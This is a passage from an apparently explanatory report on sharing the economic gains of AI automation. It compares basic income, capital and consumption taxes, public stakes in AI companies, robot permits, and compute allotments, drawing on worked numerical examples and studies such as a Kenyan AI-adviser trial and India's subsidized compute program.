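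A basic income would cost less if it replaced existing benefits, but this could hurt the people who need help most. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Hoynes and Rothstein, which found that, compared with existing programs, a basic income would give a much larger share of the money to childless adults who are neither elderly nor disabled.

An equal payment to everyone does not change the dollar gap between any two people, so its effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays for it. Suppose a worker earns $20,000 in wages and an owner receives $180,000 from capital. Paying each $5,000 costs $10,000. If a tax on capital covers the cost, the worker ends up with $25,000 and the owner with $175,000. If a tax on wages covers it, the worker ends up with $15,000 and the owner with $185,000.

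Growiec and colleagues add that a fixed payment would soon become insignificant in a fast-growing economy, so they recommend tying it to capital income. Basic capital would not need such a rule, because its value would rise with the capital stock. It is also the only policy they consider that changes who owns capital, since taxes and basic income redistribute only the income from it.

A payment would only have to keep up with living costs to remove the living-cost trap. Tying it to capital income matters for the more demanding goal of limiting inequality.

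The same distinction applies to a token tax, a charge on the units of text or other data that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues expect it to lose its effect on inequality because they expect AI software's share of income to fall eventually. In the earlier example of full automation, a 20 percent tax on software income would raise 9 percent of output at the first stage and 2 percent at the second. But output would be about 17 times larger at the second stage, so the revenue would more than triple. A token tax could therefore help pay for a basic standard of living even after it no longer reduced inequality much.

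### Taxing spending first and capital later

The US now taxes work more heavily than investment. Dynan and colleagues estimate that extra income from AI would be taxed at about 15 percent if it all went to rich owners of capital, compared with 25.9 percent if it went to the richest fifth in their usual mix of wages and investment income. At the lower rate, the government would collect less revenue when more people needed help, and federal debt after thirty years would be higher by 45 percent of output.

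Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax does not discourage saving if its rate stays constant. With a 25 percent tax, $100 buys goods with a pre-tax price of $80. If someone saves the $100 for a year at a 10 percent return, the resulting $110 buys goods with a pre-tax price of $88, which is 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5 percent.

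A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on each. As wages shrink, more of the burden falls on existing wealth, because its owners pay the tax whenever they spend it.

This approach would tax very rich people lightly relative to their wealth, because they spend little of what they own. Someone with $100 billion who buys $1 billion of goods a year would pay $250 million at this rate, or a quarter of a percent of their fortune. If very rich people let the rest accumulate for generations, ownership would become more concentrated despite the tax. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to tax capital itself, at higher rates on larger fortunes. They also worry that the rich would delay their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

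Korinek and Lockwood agree that consumption taxes would no longer be enough if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing tree. In their basic model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the capital each year, which is a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

For example, if AI systems start with $100 trillion of capital that grows by 20 percent a year before tax, a 4 percent tax raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and leaves $115.2 trillion to keep growing. A 30 percent tax raises $36 trillion at first but makes the capital shrink, so from the eighth year it raises less than the 4 percent tax. With different assumptions about how willing people are to wait, Korinek and Lockwood get a best tax rate of about 11 percent. The model also depends on a government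 still being able to collect taxes from machines that run most of the economy.

### Should the public buy in early?

In theory, the way to share the gains that would discourage investment least is a surprise tax on existing capital, such as data centers that have already been built. But Korinek and Lockwood think this is impractical, because investors who have lost capital to one surprise tax will expect another. Sanders's stock tax has this problem, because even if the law called it a one-time tax, someone deciding whether to fund the next AI company would have to consider whether Congress might do it again.

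One proposal is for governments to acquire shares before the gains from AI arrive. The shares would then work as insurance, because they should pay more if AI replaces workers and people need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares would earn little, but people would keep their wages.

The insurance is imperfect, because the companies that build AI might not be the ones that profit from it. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, as happened with the railroads. A fund invested broadly would offer better protection than one that held only a few AI developers, and OpenAI says its proposed fund could also invest in companies that use AI.

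Somebody also has to pay for the shares, and a government that buys at the market price pays in advance for the gains investors already expect. If it borrows $1 trillion at 4 percent and the shares return 10 percent in a year, it makes $60 billion after interest. If the shares fall by 30 percent, it loses $340 billion, including interest. Dynan and colleagues therefore favor considering modest purchases now, which a government could increase if AI's effects prove severe.

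Another proposed option is a law that would start stock purchases automatically once capital's share of income passed a certain level. Waiting until then would avoid unnecessary risk, but stock prices would probably already have risen.

### The case against public ownership

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but their dividends would still fall. If the fund lost half its value, a $1,030 payment would drop to $515. A household that relied on the money for rent would need some other protection, such as a reserve that kept payments steady in bad years.

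The government would also have conflicting interests as both regulator and shareholder. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 per American. Voters might oppose the rule even if it prevented serious harm. The government could also favor companies it held shares in over their competitors. The blog post about OpenAI's 5 percent offer criticizes the offer partly for creating perverse incentives.

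Sanders wants the opposite, for the public to use its votes to slow AI down when necessary. His commission could do this, but it would have to decide how much of people's dividends to give up. Its decisions could change with each president, who would choose the nominees from a bipartisan list from Congress. Dynan and colleagues note that people who fear political interference prefer a passive fund, but warn that later governments might weaken the rules keeping it passive.

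Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them overseas. The $200 million sales cutoff could also discourage smaller companies from growing past it. Fortune (2026) asked in July how the government would choose its investments and spend the income. It also pointed out that owning shares in AI companies would not necessarily make those companies pay for the disruption they caused.

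Still, public ownership has advantages over a tax on profits. When companies reduce their tax bills by moving profits abroad on paper, they have more left for shareholders, which would include a public fund. Dynan and colleagues also think a future government would find it harder to give up a stake than to cut a tax rate.

### Would the capital leave?

A country that taxes capital heavily may drive it away. Investors can build their next factories or data centers elsewhere without moving existing ones. Trammell and Patel point out that this happens faster when returns are high. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new earnings into the one with lower taxes. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or after one year at a 50 percent return.

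Automation would also make moving easier in other ways. Factories that needed no workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Owners whose equipment wears out quickly also have more frequent chances to rebuild elsewhere.

Governments could instead tax capital owners where they live, even if their capital is elsewhere. Trammell and Patel note that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates by Boll, Saez and Zucman that a permanent wealth tax in California would raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires left. But leaving California may be quite different from leaving the US, and the estimates do not cover an economy in which machines do most of the work.

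A proposal that Growiec and colleagues attribute to the economist Mark Garman would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its U.S. sales. A company that moved its data centers abroad would still owe the same amount if its sales to Americans didn't change.

International agreement would be the most complete solution but could also be the hardest to achieve, because each country gains by attracting capital from the others. Today larger countries can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too powerful to punish. They see some hope that AI could help governments monitor one another and make credible commitments.

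Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal by Larsen and co-authors for countries to cap the total number of robots and AI chips, sell permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Owners would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid. The plan would work only if the countries involved could stop production elsewhere.

### What would capital taxes do to growth?

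If machines can build more machines without people, the economy's growth depends on how much owners reinvest, so a tax on their returns slows growth. If owners earn 20 percent a year and reinvest everything, output grows at the same rate. If a government takes a quarter of their returns and the recipients spend the money, growth falls to 15 percent. After twenty years, the economy is 16 times its original size instead of 38.

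This is a large loss, but it wouldn't affect people without capital or wages, who would receive nothing from the bigger economy. Trammell and Patel accept this loss because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. If the aim were only to keep everyone out of poverty, a much lower tax would be enough and would reduce growth less.

A capital tax could do more harm before full automation because, as Albrecht warned, it can lower wages while most people still depend on them. A tax introduced too early could push some households below the living-cost threshold it was supposed to help them cross.

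### Land and inheritances

A land tax avoids both problems, since owners cannot move land abroad and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But it cannot raise more than the land earns. Trammell and Patel put the share of income from all natural resources at 5 percent at most. If that holds for the US, a tax that took all of this income would raise less than $5,000 per American, about a third of the shortfall in the illustration, though it could raise more as the economy grew. It is also hard in practice to separate the value of land from the value of buildings, irrigation and other improvements.

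Inheritance taxes may also do less harm than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend while alive. Taxing it should have little effect on how much they save. They suggest using the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. This would directly help people who reached adulthood after wages had fallen.

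Dynan and colleagues mention Liscow's narrower recommendation to end a US tax rule that benefits heirs. Under current law, if someone buys shares for $1 million and dies when the shares are worth $10 million, the heirs can sell them at that price without owing capital gains tax on the $9 million increase. Ending this rule would not require a new kind of tax.

Inheritance taxes raise money only when someone dies, so they could not provide funds quickly if wages collapsed. They would also do little to limit fortunes held by charitable foundations, or by people who lived much longer because of AI-driven medicine.

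### Could the winners block redistribution?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in a democracy once most income comes from capital, because there would be less need to reward effort and because many people consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

Dynan and colleagues describe a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how to make sure people had an income if AI and robots did almost all paid work. Only 6 percent wanted no general help from the government, while 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 percent a monthly payment to every adult. Support for government help may therefore not translate into support for a dividend. In the same survey, 67 percent thought a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad.

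Some politicians in both parties like the idea of a public stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump, talking in June about AI companies "giving back something to the public", predicted that "the public will become very rich". But politicians who support a voluntary gift from companies may not support a tax large enough to pay everyone's living costs.

The counterargument is that people with most of the wealth may also have most of the political power. Workers have historically been able to demand a share of the gains partly because employers needed them. If machines replaced workers, strikes would lose their force, and a government with a robotic army might not need popular support. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for basic income payments that grow more slowly than owners' income, which would weaken the basic income without abolishing it.

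Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being useful. Ordinary people could also draw power from their ability to cause damage, which AI might increase. This would be a dangerous way to preserve democracy, and they acknowledge that democracy will not survive automatically.

The timing of reform may matter as much as its design. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof that the gains from AI have gone to a few people could rule out some policies, because those people would by then be better able to resist them. A government that acts early risks paying for a problem that never arrives. But people are in a stronger position to demand a stake while they still earn wages and their votes and work still matter to those in power.

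## Would access to compute and AI tools be enough?

Cheap AI tools and computing power can help people earn more if they already have customers, skills or some capital. They would probably do little for people who have none of these. Giving people an allotment of compute they could sell would help even this group, but mainly because it would work like a cash dividend.

Three different policies go by names like "universal basic compute" or "access to AI". The table shows how each would affect the household in the earlier illustration, which earns $5,000 a year, needs $20,000 and owns nothing.

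| Policy | What people receive | Effect on the household |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Free or cheap use of a tutor, adviser or assistant | Might raise its earnings |
| Subsidized compute | Cheap chip time for approved projects | None directly, unless a member runs such a project |
| Tradable allotment | A share of computing power to use or sell | Adds income even if nobody in the household can use it |

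### An AI adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. They gave a randomly selected group a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

The researchers could not distinguish the average effect on revenue and profit from zero. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar answers, but they differed in which advice they followed.

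Effects of this size would matter most to people who are close to covering their living costs. Suppose two households each earn $18,000 from a business, need $20,000 for living costs and can invest at 10 percent. Each household's wealth can grow only above a threshold of $20,000. If an adviser raises one household's earnings by 15 percent, to $20,700, its threshold disappears. If the other's earnings fall by 10 percent, to $16,200, its threshold rises to $38,000. For the household that earns $5,000, a 15 percent gain would lower the threshold from $150,000 to $142,500.

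Five months is too short to show whether the struggling owners recovered. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 and can do some of the work themselves. That might help owners who find it hard to judge advice, or it might let them carry out a bad plan faster.

More recent research has not settled which is more likely. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes both benefits and harms, which depend partly on entrepreneurs' expertise and how they use AI. It cites a survey in which 47 percent of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier.

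*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found in experiments that AI raised sales in several parts of a large online retailer's business, with prices and other inputs unchanged. But the retailer had picked the seven uses it thought most promising, and it already had products and customers, so someone with nothing to sell could not expect the same result.

In *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) worked with entrepreneurs who had few resources. AI can put a wrong price or an invented product into a business plan, which could lead a lender to reject the applicant. The researchers therefore added a feature to BizChat, an AI planning tool, that links each claim in a plan to what the entrepreneur typed. Fourteen people then checked their plans together at workshops in Maryland. The study did not measure whether anyone earned more, but it suggests that a free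 tool may need to be offered with workshops, which require funding.

### Tutors and lenders

The evidence on tutoring is more encouraging. Rori, an AI math tutor used in Ghana, raised students' math scores at very low cost, and cheaper schooling could end the schooling trap. But better math skills help a family escape poverty only if someone will pay for them.

AI might also reduce the cost of lending. In Galor and Zeira's model, loans are expensive because lenders have to track borrowers. In the illustration, each dollar a lender spends on tracking adds $2 to the borrower's cost of running away. If better software raised that to $3, the borrowing rate would fall from 2 to 1.25 per generation and the threshold would disappear. A student who inherited 4, the poor steady state, could then go to school, repay her loan and leave 5.25 to her child.

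That calculation covers only tracking. Credit scoring, which predicts who will repay or profit from a loan, could work against the poorest. The Egyptian trial of larger loans suggests that better predictions could spare some people a harmful loan, but the predictions would not give them another way to raise money. Accurate scoring would also give a low score to a worker if AI had cut their wages.

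### Who gets public compute?

In the US, the National Science Foundation runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers and educators access to computing power, data and models. Its pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, with help from over 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists a $35 million award for an operations center, which will coordinate the program and train its users.

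The pilot's call for proposals, which Granted AI reproduces, invites applications from researchers, educators, nonprofits and public agencies. Start-ups and small businesses qualify if they have federal grants. Someone who has lost a job and wants to start a company would not normally qualify.

India's program is more open to business. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission with 103.72 billion rupees, or more than $1 billion, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. India's Press Information Bureau says the mission offers more than 38,000 advanced chips for 65 rupees an hour each, or roughly 70 cents. The country's IT minister had earlier put the global price at $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

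Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in March 2026 that government bodies had 78 of the first 190 approved projects, start-ups and small businesses 76, universities and other researchers 27, and students and early-career researchers 9.

By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million hours of chip time, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, which would cost around $27,000 at the subsidized price and nearly $110,000 at the global price the minister cited. The saving could matter a great deal to a start-up, but a person with no capital could not pay even the subsidized price.

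Chip supply does not seem to be the main limit. The approved hours would keep 38,000 chips busy for only about ten days, so either approvals are slow or few eligible applicants have projects that need much compute. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the mission's suppliers may look for customers abroad.

People in the industry disagree about who should get the chips. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, warning that allocating them first come, first served would favor institutions that are good at writing proposals. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips in a few strong organizations, because scale matters so much in building advanced models. Balaji's approach may be the better way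 to build a national AI industry, but it would do little to spread ownership.

Investors have already concentrated their money in one start-up, Sarvam, which was among 12 that the government selected from more than 500 proposals under the mission. Sarvam then raised $345 million in 2026, or 87 percent of all funding for start-ups working on AI for Indian languages, according to Das (2026) in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the government is set to take 1 to 2 percent of the company in connection with its subsidized compute. At a valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, or one to two cents per Indian.

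Even the firms that get chips need longer leases and good data. One consultant told Singh that leases end after seven days, which is risky for a company partway through adapting a model, and that customers often expect fixed prices for much longer. Subbarao noted that nearly half the mission's budget goes to compute and only a small part to data, although a model for Indian languages needs a lot of good training text.

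Poor people may therefore gain more from using what these firms build than from receiving compute. For example, a farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri could use a weather service that works in her language.

### A slice of compute for everyone

Sam Altman's idea is different because people would not need a project. TechSpot recounts that he imagined on a podcast everyone getting a share of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarizes a later interview in which he extended this to an equal share for every person on Earth, which people could also pool. Asia Business Daily links the proposal to a worry that if AI became scarce and expensive, the rich would get most of it.

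Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes Altman as suggesting one trillion tokens for each person. At $1 per million tokens, that would be worth $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion for eight billion people. This is more than sixty times the world's annual output, so the price would collapse long before everyone had sold. Even an allotment worth $15,000 a year, enough to cover the shortfall in the illustration, would cost about $120 trillion a year worldwide, roughly the world's entire annual output.

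A more modest version would pay very little at first. If all the world's AI compute rented for $1 trillion a year and governments gave away a quarter of it in equal shares, each person's share would be worth about $31 a year.

For most poor people, selling their compute would be the sensible choice. A household that sells an allotment worth $5,000 a year is in the same position as one that receives a $5,000 annual dividend. The danger, as with a stake in a public fund, is that the household might sell the right to all its future allotments and spend the money. A law could let people sell the current month's compute but not future allotments.

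It would also matter whether the allotment was a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the total. Suppose a household receives 2,000 chip-hours a year, worth $2.50 each. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, the allotment's value drops from $5,000 to about $1,700 after three years. If the household instead receives a fixed share and total compute doubles every year, the value rises by 40 percent a year despite the falling price.

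Compute is a poor way to store wealth because nobody can save an hour of chip time for later. A family that wanted to build up capital would have to sell its allotment and invest the proceeds. But unlike a fixed sum of cash, the allotment would become more valuable if AI became scarce and expensive, as Altman fears.

In Restrepo's model, a person whose work computers could do for $5,000 a year can earn no more than that. Giving her compute worth $5,000 a year would bring her income to at most $10,000, but she would need $15,000 to cover her living costs. Governments would also have to buy the compute or take it from its owners, so they would face much the same choice about who pays as they would with a dividend.

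### Selling the right to build

Governments could also sell a limited number of permits to build robots and AI chips, as Larsen and co-authors propose in a scenario they call Plan A. Growiec and colleagues show that, in their framework, this policy is equivalent to a tax on compute and robots plus a basic income that rises with the revenue. The policy spreads the income from the machines but leaves their ownership as concentrated as before.

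The payments could be large. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary, quotes a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 per robot permit. If the cap had quadrupled over the previous year, the government would have sold 60 million new permits for $12 trillion. That is about $35,000 per American, more than twice the shortfall in the illustration.

These numbers come from a hypothetical scenario with extremely fast growth. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, so most people would need the dividend or some other income. The commentary's author would expect an even higher permit price under the plan's assumptions, but thinks the limit on robots would slow growth significantly. If permits never expired, the government could raise money only by allowing more machines, so the dividend would end when the cap stopped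 rising.

Permits could also make it harder for small businesses to own machines. If a robot cost $20,000 to build and its permit cost $200,000, a workshop would need $220,000 to own one. It could rent a robot instead, but then the income from owning it would go to someone else. A policy that removed the living-cost trap could therefore create a new indivisible investment.

### What the tools would have to unlock

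The most successful grants in poor countries helped people move into better work by buying animals, opening shops or traveling to distant cities. An AI tool can do the same for people who lack only knowledge. For others, its value depends on what they already have. If a sewing machine brings in $50 a month and good advice raises that by 15 percent, the advice is worth $7.50 a month, but only to a tailor who has a machine.

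This suggests adding AI tools to grants rather than replacing grants with them. In graduation programs, software might take over some of the coaching at a much lower cost. The Kenyan results are a reason to keep a person involved, at least for struggling owners who have trouble telling good advice from bad. A trial could test whether grants and AI tools work better together by giving some households an asset, others an AI adviser, others both, and a comparison group neither.

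People given such a package would still need work that pays. If machines could sew more cheaply than the tailor, her sewing machine and her adviser would not be worth much, and she would have to live on a dividend or on whatever she could get for her share of compute.
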